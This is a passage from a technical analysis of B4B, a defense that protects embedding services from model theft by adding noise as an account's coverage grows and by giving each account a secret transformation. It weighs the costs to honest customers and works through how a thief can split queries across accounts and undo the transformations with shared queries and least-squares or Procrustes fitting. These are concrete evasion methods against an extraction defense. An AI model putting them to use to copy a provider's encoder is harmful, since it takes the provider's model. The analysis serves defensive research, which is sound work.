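| Settings | Customer | Copy, 50,000 queries | Copy, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1, β = 80% | 90.24% | 35.72% | 12.01% |
| λ = 10⁻⁴, α = 1, β = 80% | 90.02% | 28.22% | 17.73% |
| λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1, β = 50% | 90.27% | 15.52% | 16.27% |
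| λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1, β = 30% | 88.10% | 30.82% | 9.57% |
| λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 0.1, β = 30% | 90.17% | 19.95% | 10.35% |

Raising λ a hundredfold makes the noise start sooner. At 30% coverage, σ is about 0.003, seventeen times its value under the original setting, while σ at 80% stays at 1. The customer still loses less than half a point, but Dubiński and colleagues warn that the customer might lose more on a task harder than CIFAR10.

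Lowering β to 30% is the only change that clearly hurts a customer. CIFAR10 fills somewhat less than 30% of the buckets, so the customer with this task is then close to the steep part of the curve and loses 2.3 points of accuracy. Customers with the three other tasks lose at most 1.1 points. Reducing α to 0.1 brings the CIFAR10 customer's accuracy back to 90.17%.

The thief's results are less consistent. Lowering β from 50% to 30% adds noise at every level of coverage, yet the copy made with 50,000 queries improved from 15.52% to 30.82%. Reducing α weakens the noise, yet the copy got worse. The paper's error margins, mostly well under half a point, are too small to explain these changes. They probably describe repeated training of the probe on one copy, while the thief's training of the copy itself varies much more. A difference of ten or fifteen points between two copies may therefore be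 mostly luck. It is still safe to conclude that every stricter setting leaves the thief with a poor copy.

Of these settings, β = 50% looks best for the four customers in the test. They lose at most half a point, and the copy does badly even with 50,000 queries. The argument for keeping β at 80% rests on customers with broader tasks, who were not in the test.

### Honest customers who look like thieves

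Dubiński and colleagues found that ImageNet's dog pictures have intermediate coverage, and they conclude that a customer whose task is that broad receives clean embeddings. But they measured only coverage and did not train a classifier on the noisy embeddings. By the formula, a customer at 50% coverage would get σ = 0.006 if β is 80%, which should be harmless, but σ = 1 if β is 50%.

A customer who wants to sort photographs into all thousand ImageNet classes would be worse off. ImageNet has about a million training images, and sending the first tenth of them brings an account to 80% coverage. Researchers routinely train linear probes on ImageNet to compare image encoders, but this defense could not distinguish a customer doing so from the thief in the experiments, who sends the same images.

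Text services probably have more customers like this than image services do, since search is one of the main uses of text embeddings. A company that builds a search engine over an encyclopedia or a general collection of web pages needs an embedding for every passage, on every subject the collection covers. Tamber and colleagues used a set of passages to copy OpenAI's encoder, and a company that wanted to search those passages would send much the same texts as they did. No measure of coverage can separate the two accounts, because they differ only in what their owners do with the embeddings.

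Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, shows how broad a real workload can be. *Two years of vector search at Notion* (Gondi, Liu and colleagues) describes a search feature that the company launched in November 2023. To index customers' documents, Notion cut them into passages, sent the passages to an outside provider's embedding service and stored the vectors. Millions of workspaces soon joined the waitlist, which Notion had cleared by April 2024. By late 2024 it was moving a database of several billion objects. Those workspaces belong to people in all kinds of work, so an account carrying all their text would probably fill as much of the table as any thief's account would.

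The same account also shows why coverage is a fairer measure than volume. Until July 2025, Notion resent every passage of a page to the service whenever someone edited even a single character. Eliminating the repeats cut its data volume by 70%. A rule that counts queries would have counted all those repeats against Notion, while a bucket table would have ignored them, because an unchanged passage lands in a bucket the account has already marked.

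Accounts used by intermediaries and evaluators can also be broad. OpenRouter's *Embeddings* describes a single interface through which developers can reach several providers' embedding models. If a provider sees all of an intermediary's traffic as one account, a thousand developers with narrow tasks will look like one user exploring the whole space. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) compares a commercial embedding service with freely available models to find out when the service is worth its extra cost and delay, and it uses results from MTEB, a benchmark with eight categories of task. An evaluator who ran such a broad benchmark through one account might unknowingly report the effect of the penalty as the encoder's quality.

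The number of honest customers with broad workloads matters as much as how broad those workloads are. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, of which 10 belong to thieves and 200 to honest companies with broad workloads. A rule that caught every broad account would penalize 20 honest customers for each thief. The real proportions are unknown, and no provider seems to have published the coverage of its customers' accounts. Dubiński and colleagues tested accuracy only on narrow tasks, and Xu and colleagues left out broad customers because they considered them rare.

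Honest companies are also easier to catch than thieves. A company with a large search index has no reason to hide and usually keeps it under one account, but a thief can open many. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three AI laboratories extracted the abilities of its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Claude is a chat model, but with the same number of queries to an embedding service, an account could mark at most 670 of 4,096 buckets, or 16%. With the settings for SimSiam, its noise would stay below 0.00002. Without per-user transformations to keep such accounts from pooling their answers, the noise would fall mainly on honest customers.

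### What the noise would do to a search engine

Dubiński and colleagues measured the harm to customers by training classifiers. Search may be more sensitive to noise because it compares individual vectors and has no training step that could average the noise out.

Suppose a text service returns embeddings of length 1 with 3,072 numbers each, and a customer ranks passages by the dot product of the query's vector *q* and each passage's vector *d*. If the service adds independent noise ε to the query and δ to the passage, the score becomes

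$$(q+\varepsilon)\cdot(d+\delta)=q\cdot d+q\cdot\delta+\varepsilon\cdot d+\varepsilon\cdot\delta$$

The first term is the correct score and the other three are errors. Since *q* and *d* have length 1, the two middle terms each have variance σ². The last term adds up 3,072 products of independent noise values, so its variance is 3,072σ⁴. The standard deviation of the total error is

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2+3072\,\sigma^4}$$

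With the settings for SimSiam, this comes to 0.0003 at 30% coverage, 0.008 at 50%, 0.07 at 60% and 1.8 at 70%. Correct scores lie between −1 and 1, and passages competing for the top places often differ by only a few hundredths. The customer would notice some shuffling of close results at 50% coverage, serious errors at 60% and an almost random ranking at 70%. These errors appear well before the 80% coverage that the company meant to allow, because α = 1 is far too large for vectors of length 1. Setting α to about 0.03 would delay the serious errors until 80%.

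The order of the customer's queries matters too. Passages the customer embedded early have clean vectors, while later ones have noisy vectors. Its users' searches come last, and each one needs a fresh embedding. Dubiński and colleagues describe no rule for clearing an account's table, so once a customer has crossed the threshold, noise would affect every later search, including searches among passages with clean vectors.

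Clearing the table every month would help such a customer, but it would also help a patient thief. The provider could instead exempt accounts it has checked, for example by signing a contract with a large customer. That would protect the customers it knows about, and it could still use the table to track the rest. It would also move part of the defense from the embedding space to ordinary background checks, which a thief with a plausible business could pass.

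### What providers do now

Providers do not appear to document any penalty for coverage or any deliberate noise in the embeddings they sell. Their published rules concern the amount of text. OpenAI, for example, bills embeddings by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that the model processes), regardless of how varied the texts are.

Several providers make bulk use cheaper. OpenAI's *Batch API* offers half price and higher limits to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results, and it lists embedding repositories of content as a suitable use. OpenAI says one batch may contain up to 50,000 embedding inputs, the same size as the smaller theft in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. Google's *Gemini Batch API now supports Embeddings and OpenAI Compatibility* announces the same discount, which lowers the price to 7.5 cents per million input tokens. These offers are meant for customers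 such as a company with a broad collection to index, and a coverage penalty would penalize that company for the use the discount encourages.

The closest thing to a penalty in providers' documentation is a slowdown. According to ZeroEntropy's *Embed*, a customer organization may by default send 500,000 bytes a minute. Above that, the service responds in a slower mode, and above 5 million bytes a minute it refuses requests. Each text counts as its length plus 150 bytes, so a thief with 850-byte passages could send 500 a minute and collect 50,000 embeddings in 100 minutes without being slowed down.

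Large customers can also leave. In July 2025, Notion began moving its embedding work to freely available models on rented computers. Gondi and colleagues mention cost, dependence on the provider's reliability and the delay of calling an outside service. They expect to cut the cost of their embedding infrastructure by more than 90%. If a provider's outputs got worse as a customer's business grew, that customer would have another reason to leave. The provider may well lose more from mistaken penalties than from a stolen encoder.

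### Penalties other than noise

Dubiński and colleagues list several other penalties that a company could tie to coverage, though they tested none of them. The company could charge more per query as coverage grows or demand a computational puzzle before each answer, as the proof-of-work defense does. It could also use proof of elapsed time to make the user wait. The server sets a waiting time, and the user's processor must stay reserved until it can prove that the time has passed. This method requires special processor instructions or a cloud service that offers them. Because the length of the wait would reveal the cost function, the researchers suggest splitting it into random shorter waits. The company could also require users to prove that they have set aside disk space, or compress the embeddings more as coverage rises.

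These penalties affect different people. Delay hardly affects an indexing job or a thief, who can leave a program running for weeks. It would hurt a live search engine, where the user waits while the service embeds the query. Compression can hurt customers more than the thief, as it did when Liu and colleagues kept only the largest numbers in each embedding. Disk space is cheap for anyone with the equipment to train an encoder.

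A price increase would have to be very large to stop a thief. Tamber and colleagues paid about 88 dollars for their embeddings, so even a hundredfold increase on every query would bring the bill to only 8,800 dollars, and an honest company indexing the same passages would face the same increase. But a customer can see a higher price on the bill, ask about it and negotiate an exemption. Noise doesn't appear on the bill, so a customer with a growing search engine might spend months looking for the fault in its own software.

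## What does a separate embedding space for each account preserve, and what does it break?

A thief who splits queries among several accounts can keep the noise on each one low, so the service also gives every account its own secret transformation. It draws the transformation at random when the customer opens the account.

Dubiński and colleagues require that these transformations keep a customer's downstream task working and be hard for an attacker to reverse, so that he cannot simply combine the answers from two accounts into one training set. These requirements conflict. A function that preserves every distance between embeddings is ideal for the customer, but it leaves the cat photo exactly as far from the truck photo in one account as in the other.

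### The five transformations

The table applies each of the five transformations to the vector (3, −1, 2).

| Transformation | What the service does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | multiplies by a secret matrix and adds a secret vector | (2, 4, 5) |
| Padding | appends constants, here 7 and 7 | (3, −1, 2, 7, 7) |
| Inserted constants | puts constants at secret positions | (3, 7, −1, 7, 2) |
| Shuffling | puts the numbers in a secret order | (2, 3, −1) |
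| Binary code | replaces the vector with digits that record where it lies | (1, 0, 1, 0) |

The affine map in the first row adds the second number to the first, adds 5 to the second, then doubles the third and adds 1. For the binary code, the service divides the space at random, for example with random planes, as in the hashing that measures coverage. The four planes here are perpendicular to the vectors (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1), whose dot products with the embedding are 1, −2, 1 and −1.

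Each account has its own matrix, constants, order and planes, which stay fixed. The service can also chain the transformations, for example an affine map followed by padding and shuffling. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a small extra neural layer trained to keep embeddings good only in the buckets an account uses often. This layer would have to stay fixed too, because retraining it would make a customer's new vectors incompatible with those already stored.

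### Classifiers

A linear probe computes its scores as *Wr* + *b*, where *r* is the embedding, *W* a matrix of weights and *b* a vector of constants. If the service returns *Ar* + *c* instead, with an invertible matrix *A*, then

$$Wr+b=\left(WA^{-1}\right)(Ar+c)+\left(b-WA^{-1}c\right)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the transformed embedding that gives exactly the same scores, so every probe on the original embeddings has an equally good counterpart on the transformed ones. The same holds for shuffling, which is a special affine map, and for padding and inserted constants, since the probe can give the constants a weight of zero.

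Training may not find that probe, though. If the matrix stretches some directions much more than others, the usual training methods take longer to find it. Dubiński and colleagues measured the effect by training probes on transformed embeddings without any noise.

| Transformation | SimSiam, CIFAR10 | SimSiam, house numbers | DINO, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.41% | 75.47% | 70.66% |
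| affine | 90.24% | 74.96% | 69.77% |
| padding and shuffling | 90.40% | 75.47% | 70.44% |
| affine, padding and shuffling | 90.18% | 74.86% | 69.49% |
| binary code | 88.78% | 68.42% | 59.53% |

The first three transformations lower accuracy by at most 1.2 points, as the algebra suggests. The binary code lowers it on house numbers by 7 points with SimSiam and 11 with DINO. These losses contradict Dubiński and colleagues' conclusion that the transformations do not harm customers, even though they tuned the code's length to preserve all the information in the embedding. The encoders learned from ImageNet photographs, so the differences between digits may be small details of their embeddings that a binary code loses.

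*Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) provides similar evidence for text. It examines rotating, rescaling and shifting embeddings, which a thief might do to disguise a stolen encoder. Prediction networks trained on the altered embeddings were not significantly less accurate.

The algebra covers only linear classifiers. OpenAI's guide includes an example that uses a random forest to predict the star ratings of food reviews. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, which test one number of the embedding at a time. Shuffling the numbers makes no difference, but a rotation mixes them and gives the trees different features to test. The effect is probably small, because single numbers in an embedding rarely mean much, but no one seems to have measured it for this defense.

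### Search

Search has no training step that could undo a transformation, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test it. The method OpenAI describes for classifying text without labeled examples has no such step either. It compares a text's embedding with the embeddings of the class names.

An invertible affine map can change which passage is nearest to a query, for example if the service turns every vector (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*, *y*).

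| | Original | Cosine with query | Transformed | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0) | | (1, 0) | |
| Passage A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.32 |
| Passage B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | (1.4, −0.8) | 0.87 |

Passage B is now a better match than passage A, which reverses the original order. Ranking by straight-line distance gives the same reversal. A 90-degree rotation would instead have turned the three vectors into (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), leaving the cosines at 0.80 and 0.60. The linear maps that preserve all angles are rotations and reflections, including shuffles of the coordinates, possibly with a change of scale.

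| Transformation | Linear probe | Ranking by distance | Ranking by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotation, shuffling | same | same | same |
| padding, inserted constants | same | same | same if all vectors have length 1 |
| adding a fixed vector | same | same | can change |
| general invertible matrix | same | can change | can change |
| binary code | less accurate | approximate | approximate |

Padding preserves the ranking of vectors of length 1, such as OpenAI's, but it moves their scores closer together. If *K* is the sum of the squares of the added constants, a cosine of *s* becomes (*s* + *K*)/(1 + *K*). With two constants of 7, scores of 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.998 and 0.996, and even opposite vectors score 0.98. A customer who flags two documents as duplicates when their cosine exceeds 0.9 would then flag every pair.

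Adding a fixed vector gives an advantage to passages that point in the direction of that vector, whatever the query. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested one such shift, subtracting the average document embedding from both passages and queries, on ten combinations of encoder and search test. The nDCG score for the first ten results, which runs from 0 to 1, fell in every case, by between 0.007 and 0.080. The largest drop was from 0.346 to 0.266. A secret shift longer than the average embedding would probably lower the score more.

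How much a general matrix changes the cosine between two embeddings depends on how the company draws it. If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, a cosine of *s* between two embeddings of *n* numbers typically changes by about (1 − *s*²)/√*n*. For 3,072 numbers and a cosine of 0.5, that is 0.014, enough to reorder close matches without ruining search. Binary codes add a larger error. With 2,048 binary digits, each recording which side of a random plane the embedding lies on, the share of digits that differ between two codes gives the angle between the embeddings to within about 2 degrees, an error of about 0.03 in the cosine at 60 degrees.

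A company selling text embeddings should therefore use a rotation, even though it is a smaller secret than a general affine map. For embeddings of 3,072 numbers, a rotation has about 4.7 million free parameters and a general affine map has 9.4 million.

Even a rotation breaks one feature that providers advertise, the ability to shorten embeddings. OpenAI and Google train their encoders so that the first numbers of an embedding carry most of its information, and customers can drop the rest to save storage. OpenAI reports that text-embedding-3-large cut from 3,072 numbers to 256 still outperforms an older model with 1,536. Google reports that gemini-embedding-001 scores 68.17 at 1,536 numbers and 66.19 at 256. A rotation spreads the information evenly, so a customer who kept the first 256 numbers would be keeping 256 arbitrary directions, and a cosine of 0.5 would typically be off by around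 0.05. The service could shorten the embedding before rotating it, but this doesn't help customers who shorten vectors they have already stored. Rotating the first 256 numbers separately from the others would help them, though it leaves less to keep secret.

### Keyed transformations built for search

Two recent lines of work use secret transformations to protect stored documents rather than the embedding service. These transformations had to preserve search, so both lines of work tested whether they did. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

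The first concerns a company whose documents fall under different access policies but share one database. A trusted server holds a secret transformation for each policy. It transforms each document's embedding before storing it, and transforms each query with the secret of a policy the user belongs to. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, describe the published designs with one formula:

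$$v'=N\big(\,[\,g(R_p e+n)\,;\;M a_p\,]\,\big)$$

Here *e* is the embedding, *R*ₚ a rotation for policy *p*, *n* a little noise, and *g* an optional nonlinear function. The anchor *a*ₚ is a vector of extra numbers assigned to the policy, *M* sets its size, and *N* rescales the result to length 1. The designs use different parts of this formula. Trans-RAG uses the rotation, the noise and the nonlinear function. Another design applies the same rotation to all embeddings and separates policies only by their anchors, which amounts to padding each policy's embeddings with different constants. A third, distance-comparison-preserving encryption, shuffles the embedding's numbers with a secret key and adds noise.

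If *M*² is greater than 2, the anchor guarantees that every document under the user's policy ranks above every other document. Before rescaling, two vectors under the same policy have a dot product of at least *M*² − 1, because the anchors contribute *M*² and the embeddings at least −1. Two vectors under different policies have a dot product of at most 1, because their anchors are at right angles and contribute nothing.

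Nouyep and colleagues tested the three designs with text encoders that return 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. On 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, an ordinary search returned at least one unauthorized document for every query, and about 86% of all results were unauthorized. None of the three designs returned any unauthorized documents. On three standard search collections, each design's recall in the first ten results (the share of relevant documents found) stayed within 0.01 of ordinary search. Anchors alone returned an identical list of ten results, while Trans-RAG kept 91% to 95% of the list and the encryption scheme kept 96% to 97%. The noise evidently moves borderline passages in and out of the list without losing many relevant ones.

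The anchor design's code uses a padding constant of a billion, which is meant for a database that ranks by straight-line distance. In their tests with a database that ranks by cosine, recall fell to 0.02 because the differences between scores became too small for the computer to represent.

The second design is SHARD, in which a data owner stores embeddings on an untrusted server. It has a separate key for each region of the space:

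1. The owner subtracts the average embedding and rotates the result so that the directions with the most variation come first.
2. The first quarter of the numbers, the prefix, stays readable.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the documents into cells by their prefixes.
4. Each cell gets its own secret rotation, which the owner applies to the remaining numbers of every document in the cell.

To search, the owner uses the prefixes to pick 200 candidates, rotates the rest of the query with the key of each cell that contains a candidate, and adds the two parts of the score. The query and document in each comparison have the same rotation, so it cancels out. The owner subtracts the average from the documents but not from the query, so each score equals the original dot product minus an amount that is the same for all documents. In Kurilenko's ten tests, nDCG stayed within 0.009 of ordinary search,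 and the small losses came from relevant documents missing from the 200 candidates.

SHARD adds work to each query. With 256 cells, the candidates for one query lie in about 30 cells, so the owner has to prepare about 30 versions of the query. An embedding service that copied this design would have to return all those versions, and the customer's search software would have to match each one to the right cell. A customer's classifier would also do worse, because a single linear probe cannot undo a different rotation in every cell and could use only the prefix.

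Both papers also report attacks that use pairs of original and transformed vectors to recover much of what these transformations hide. The main question about B4B's transformations is also whether such attacks work against them.

### What breaks between accounts

Within one account, a rotation leaves search rankings unchanged, and its main drawback is that stored embeddings can no longer be shortened well. It causes larger problems when vectors from different accounts are compared. If two accounts have independent random rotations, the cosine between a query from one and a passage from the other will be close to zero, typically within 1/√*n* for embeddings of *n* numbers, or 0.018 when *n* is 3,072. If two teams in a company fill one vector database through separate accounts, a search by the first team would return its own passages and almost never the second's, with no error message. This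 separation is useful for access control, but here the missing passages would look like a gap in the company's records. The provider could give each organization one rotation for all its accounts, but it would need to know which accounts belong together.

Customers who move data to another account must embed it all again, as they already do when they upgrade models. Google warns that the embeddings of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible and that customers who switch must re-embed all their existing data. At the price Tamber and colleagues paid OpenAI, about ten dollars per million short texts, embedding a billion passages would cost around 10,000 dollars, and the customer would also have to build a second index. The provider could convert the vectors itself without running the encoder, but it would need to be sure that both accounts belong to the same honest customer,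 because a thief with several accounts would ask for the same conversion.

Giving each account its own rotation would make published embeddings much less useful. OpenAI tells customers that they own their embeddings and may share them online. Anyone can now download such a collection and search it by buying an embedding of their query. With the rotations, only the publisher could search it, because other accounts' queries would be embedded in different spaces. Caches shared by several accounts would fail for the same reason.

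The conflict is sharpest for models marketed as sharing one embedding space. According to Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings*, all models in the Voyage 4 series produce compatible embeddings. MongoDB's *the voyage 4 series now available* explains that this lets a customer embed documents with the large model and queries with a cheaper one, whereas earlier generations required the same model for both. A provider could preserve this compatibility by applying the same rotation to all the paid models in an account.

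That does not work for the smallest model in the series, *voyage-4-nano*, which customers can download and run themselves. Voyage AI recommends it for local development and states that its embeddings are interchangeable with those of the paid models. Customers compute its vectors on their own computers, without a rotation, so the vectors would match the service's only if the provider told each customer the secret. The model had about 214,000 downloads in a month, and each copy would also give an attacker a reference for the untransformed space.

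## How many shared queries does it take to undo the transformations?

A thief with several accounts gets embeddings in a different transformed space for each account. To train one surrogate on all of them, he has to bring them into a common space. He can do this by sending the same inputs, called shared queries, through two accounts. He then uses the resulting pairs of embeddings to learn a function that maps one account's space to the other's, a step known as remapping. Sending an input a second time gives him no new training example, so the protection depends on how many shared queries he needs.

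### What the algebra requires

If the service adds no noise, a shuffle gives almost no protection. When one account receives (2, 3, −1) for a photo and another receives (−1, 2, 3), the thief can see where each number moved, so one shared query is enough as long as all the numbers in the embedding differ. He can find padding and inserted constants without any shared query, because they never change from one answer to the next.

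An affine map takes more work. If the original embedding is *r*, account 1 returns *y*₁ = *A*₁*r* + *c*₁ and account 2 returns *y*₂ = *A*₂*r* + *c*₂. Solving the second equation for *r* and substituting it into the first gives

$$y_1=M\,y_2+b,\qquad M=A_1A_2^{-1},\quad b=c_1-Mc_2$$

The function that links the two accounts is therefore also affine. The thief needs only *M* and *b*, not either account's secret or the original embedding.

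For embeddings of *d* numbers, each number in *y*₁ depends on *d* + 1 unknowns (one row of *M* and one entry of *b*). Each shared query gives one equation in these unknowns, so *d* + 1 shared queries determine the whole map, provided the embeddings don't all lie in a flat region with fewer than *d* dimensions. SimSiam's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so the thief needs 2,049 shared queries. He needs 1,537 for DINO and 3,073 for text-embedding-3-large.

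With embeddings of two numbers, three shared photos are enough:

| Input | Account 2 returns | Account 1 returns |
|---|---|---|
| shared photo A | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| shared photo B | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
| shared photo C | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| new photo | (3, 2) | not queried |

From photo A to photo B, the first number in account 2's answer rises by 1 and account 1's answer changes by (2, 1). From A to C, account 2's second number rises by 2 and account 1's answer changes by (−2, 2), or (−1, 1) per unit. In account 2's answer for the new photo, the first number is 2 higher than for A and the second is 1 higher, so account 1 would have returned (4, 0) + 2 × (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (7, 3).

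An affine map followed by padding and shuffling is still affine, so a thief needs no more shared queries to undo the whole chain than to undo the affine map alone. Dubiński and colleagues argue that chaining transformations makes it impossible to guess which one an account has, but the thief can solve equations instead of guessing.

A rotation takes almost as many shared queries to recover as a general affine map, although it has only about half as many free parameters. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, each new pair of embeddings partly repeats information from earlier pairs. For embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the thief needs 3,071 shared queries to recover a rotation and 3,073 to recover a general affine map. A company that chooses rotations to keep its customers' search rankings intact therefore loses almost no protection against this kind of recovery.

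### Fitting a map to noisy answers

With noise, no map matches every pair exactly, and the thief has to find the one with the smallest total error. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, a method for recovering text from leaked embeddings, use the standard least-squares solution. If the rows of *E*₂ are one account's answers to the shared queries and the rows of *E*₁ are the other's, the best linear map is

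$$W=(E_2^{\top}E_2)^{-1}E_2^{\top}E_1$$

This takes one step and no training. A column of ones added to *E*₂ takes care of the fixed vector *b*.

If the thief knows that the service uses rotations, he can search among rotations alone. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which also has a direct solution. He computes *E*₂ᵀ*E*₁ and factors it into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect and Σ only stretches. The best-fitting rotation or reflection is *UV*ᵀ. This fit is less sensitive to noise because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

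A standard result from regression shows how much noise matters. Suppose account 1's answers to the *m* shared queries carry independent noise with standard deviation σ, and account 2's answers are clean. If the embeddings are roughly normally distributed, least squares with 2,049 unknowns per output adds an error to each remapped number with variance of about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{2049}{m-2050}$$

With 2,100 shared queries, this is 41 times the variance of the noise. With 4,100 it is about equal to the noise variance, and with 10,000 it is a quarter of it. The thief therefore needs at least 2,049 shared queries if the answers are noiseless, and roughly twice that is sensible if they are slightly noisy. He can also reduce the noise by sending the shared queries first, while his coverage is low. Noise in account 2's answers is harder to correct for, because it distorts the fit in directions where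 the embeddings vary little.

Shared queries that resemble one another cause a similar problem. Kurilenko proves that pairs reveal a rotation only on the span of the shared embeddings, meaning all the directions that combining them can produce. If the pairs span *s* of *d* dimensions, and embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, the simplest estimate recovers on average a fraction *s*/*d* of a new vector's squared length. Ten thousand pictures of clothing might technically span all 2,048 dimensions but vary so little in some of them that slight noise hides the variation. The fitted map would then work well for clothing but badly for trucks.

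### How few pairs are enough in practice

The same unevenness helps a thief who doesn't need an exact map. Real embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, so a map that is accurate along those directions is good enough for most purposes.

Kurilenko tested this on a text encoder's embeddings, each reduced to 192 numbers and all transformed by the same secret rotation. The attacker received some pairs of original and rotated vectors, estimated the rotation from them using Procrustes analysis, and reversed it on 400 other vectors. Kurilenko then checked whether the closest of 10,000 documents to each recovered vector was the right one.

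| Known pairs | Average cosine with the true vector | Right document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% |

Recovering the rotation exactly takes 192 pairs, as expected from the algebra. About half as many are enough to identify every document. But identifying a document is easier than training a surrogate, because even a poorly recovered vector works if it is closer to the right document than to any other. A surrogate trained on vectors with a cosine of 0.62 to the true ones would learn mostly wrong directions.

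Nouyep and colleagues attacked the three access-control designs they had tested for search. Their attacker had pairs for one policy and fitted a linear map by least squares. They counted an attack as successful when a search with the recovered embeddings returned at least 80% of the correct top ten results. This took 200 to 400 pairs for every design. Encoders that output 1,024 numbers were hardly safer than those that output 384, apparently because the larger encoder's embeddings are nearly as concentrated, with 90% of the variance in 291 directions, against 159 for the smallest. The noise and the nonlinear function in some designs capped the overlap with the correct results at 86% to 94% but did not raise the number of pairs needed.

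Their other attack forged a query by applying the estimated transformation to a new query, so that it would find documents stored under the target policy. For the designs with a secret transformation per policy, this took 500 pairs for embeddings of 384 numbers and 1,200 to 1,800 pairs for embeddings of 1,024. A thief who wants to combine accounts probably needs a number of pairs between the results of the two attacks, from a few hundred to nearly twice the length of the embedding. These figures are rough because the attacks used a single sample and tried pair counts in steps of 100 or more.

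Chen and colleagues aligned embeddings from six encoders, including two of OpenAI's, with the space of a different encoder that they controlled. No exact linear map exists between two different encoders, but with 1,000 pairs the aligned vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.95 with the true ones. Two accounts at one service use the same encoder, so their spaces should be easier to align.

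However, these cosines make the method look better than it is. Dar (2025) notes in *mini-vec2vec*, discussed below, that the average embedding makes up about 30% to 70% of the length of every vector, so an alignment that got only this average right would still score well. In one of Chen and colleagues' own tests on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, adding noise of 0.05 to each number lowered the cosine only from 0.94 to 0.84, but the score for the recovered text fell from 38 to 21, on a scale where random vectors got 12.

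In the same tests, shuffling the numbers changed the cosine from 0.943 to 0.944, and multiplying by a secret matrix changed it to 0.941. Adding noise did hurt the attacker, but it also cut a customer's accuracy on a three-way classification task from 74.5% to 49.5%.

### Why binary codes resist

The binary code is the only transformation in B4B that no linear map can undo. It replaces an embedding with digits that record which side of various planes the embedding lies on. Suppose one account's plane separates left from right, and another account's plane separates up from down. If you know only that an embedding lies on the left, you can't tell whether it lies up or down. More planes narrow down the position, but two embeddings with the same code in one account can still have different codes in the other.

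If embeddings are spread evenly in all directions and the code has as many digits as the embedding had numbers, the best linear decoder recovers vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the originals. Recovery is better with longer codes or when embeddings are concentrated in few directions.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with two accounts and no noise. They trained a linear model on up to 10,000 shared queries to map the second account's embeddings into the first account's space. Then they sent 10,000 test images through both accounts and measured the cosine distance between each remapped vector and the first account's embedding of the same image. The distance was largest for the binary code, even with all 10,000 shared queries. For the affine map, an exact solution exists from 2,049 shared queries on, so any error beyond that point came from how they trained the model.

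The result holds only for a thief who fits a linear map. Dubiński and colleagues mention that a neural network could learn the nonlinear relation between two codes, but they did not test one. Binary codes also reduce accuracy for customers more than the other transformations do, and Dubiński and colleagues did not use them when testing the complete defense.

### The tests with several accounts

In those tests, the thief split 100,000 ImageNet queries among two to six accounts, each with its own affine map and its own noise. He used the first 10,000 queries of each account as shared queries, mapped the outputs from all the accounts into one space, and trained a surrogate on them. The table also gives how many different images this left him, and the result for a thief who sent all 100,000 queries through one account. Without any defense, a surrogate trained with 100,000 queries scored 68.1%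 on CIFAR10.

| Accounts × queries | Different images | CIFAR10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100,000 | 100,000 | 12.01% | 19.96% |
| 2 × 50,000 | 90,000 | 39.56% | 23.41% |
| 3 × 33,300 | 80,000 | 33.87% | 21.16% |
| 4 × 25,000 | 70,000 | 33.98% | 21.21% |
| 5 × 20,000 | 60,000 | 32.65% | 29.63% |
| 6 × 16,700 | 50,000 | 26.62% | 24.32% |

All the copies are poor, and on CIFAR10 they generally get worse as the number of accounts grows. Dubiński and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing cost and error of remapping. But splitting the queries always beat sending them all through one account. The same is true under most of the other settings they tried:

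| Encoder and settings | One account, 50,000 queries | One account, 100,000 queries | Several accounts, 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, λ = 10⁻⁴, α = 1, β = 80% | 28.22% | 17.73% | 33.43% (two) |
| SimSiam, λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1, β = 30% | 30.82% | 9.57% | 29.15% (two) |
| SimSiam, λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 0.1, β = 30% | 19.95% | 10.35% | 33.15% (four) |
| DINO, β = 60% | 42.02% | 19.27% | 45.56% (two) |

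At β = 50%, which looked like the best setting against a single account, using two accounts raised the copy's accuracy on STL10 from 12.57% to 29.57%.

With six accounts, the thief's copy reached only 26.62% accuracy, which is hard to explain by remapping alone. He had about 50,000 different images, and the same number sent through a single defended account gave a copy with 35.72% accuracy. Each of the six accounts sent only a third as many queries as that single account, so its coverage was lower and its noise lighter. The thief also had 10,000 shared queries per account, almost five times the algebraic minimum. Given both, his copy should have scored above 35.72%.

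Something other than a lack of data or the calibrated noise must have damaged the surrogate. The linear model may have fitted badly, which can happen if the affine maps stretch some directions far more than others and the thief trains the model in small steps. A direct least-squares solution would avoid that. The thief also chose one account's space as the common space, and that account's affine map may have hurt the surrogate directly, as an affine map may have done for the thief with one account. Until someone repeats the test with exactly computed maps and no noise, the table shows only how well one particular thief did, and a better-prepared one might do much better.

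### What ten accounts leave

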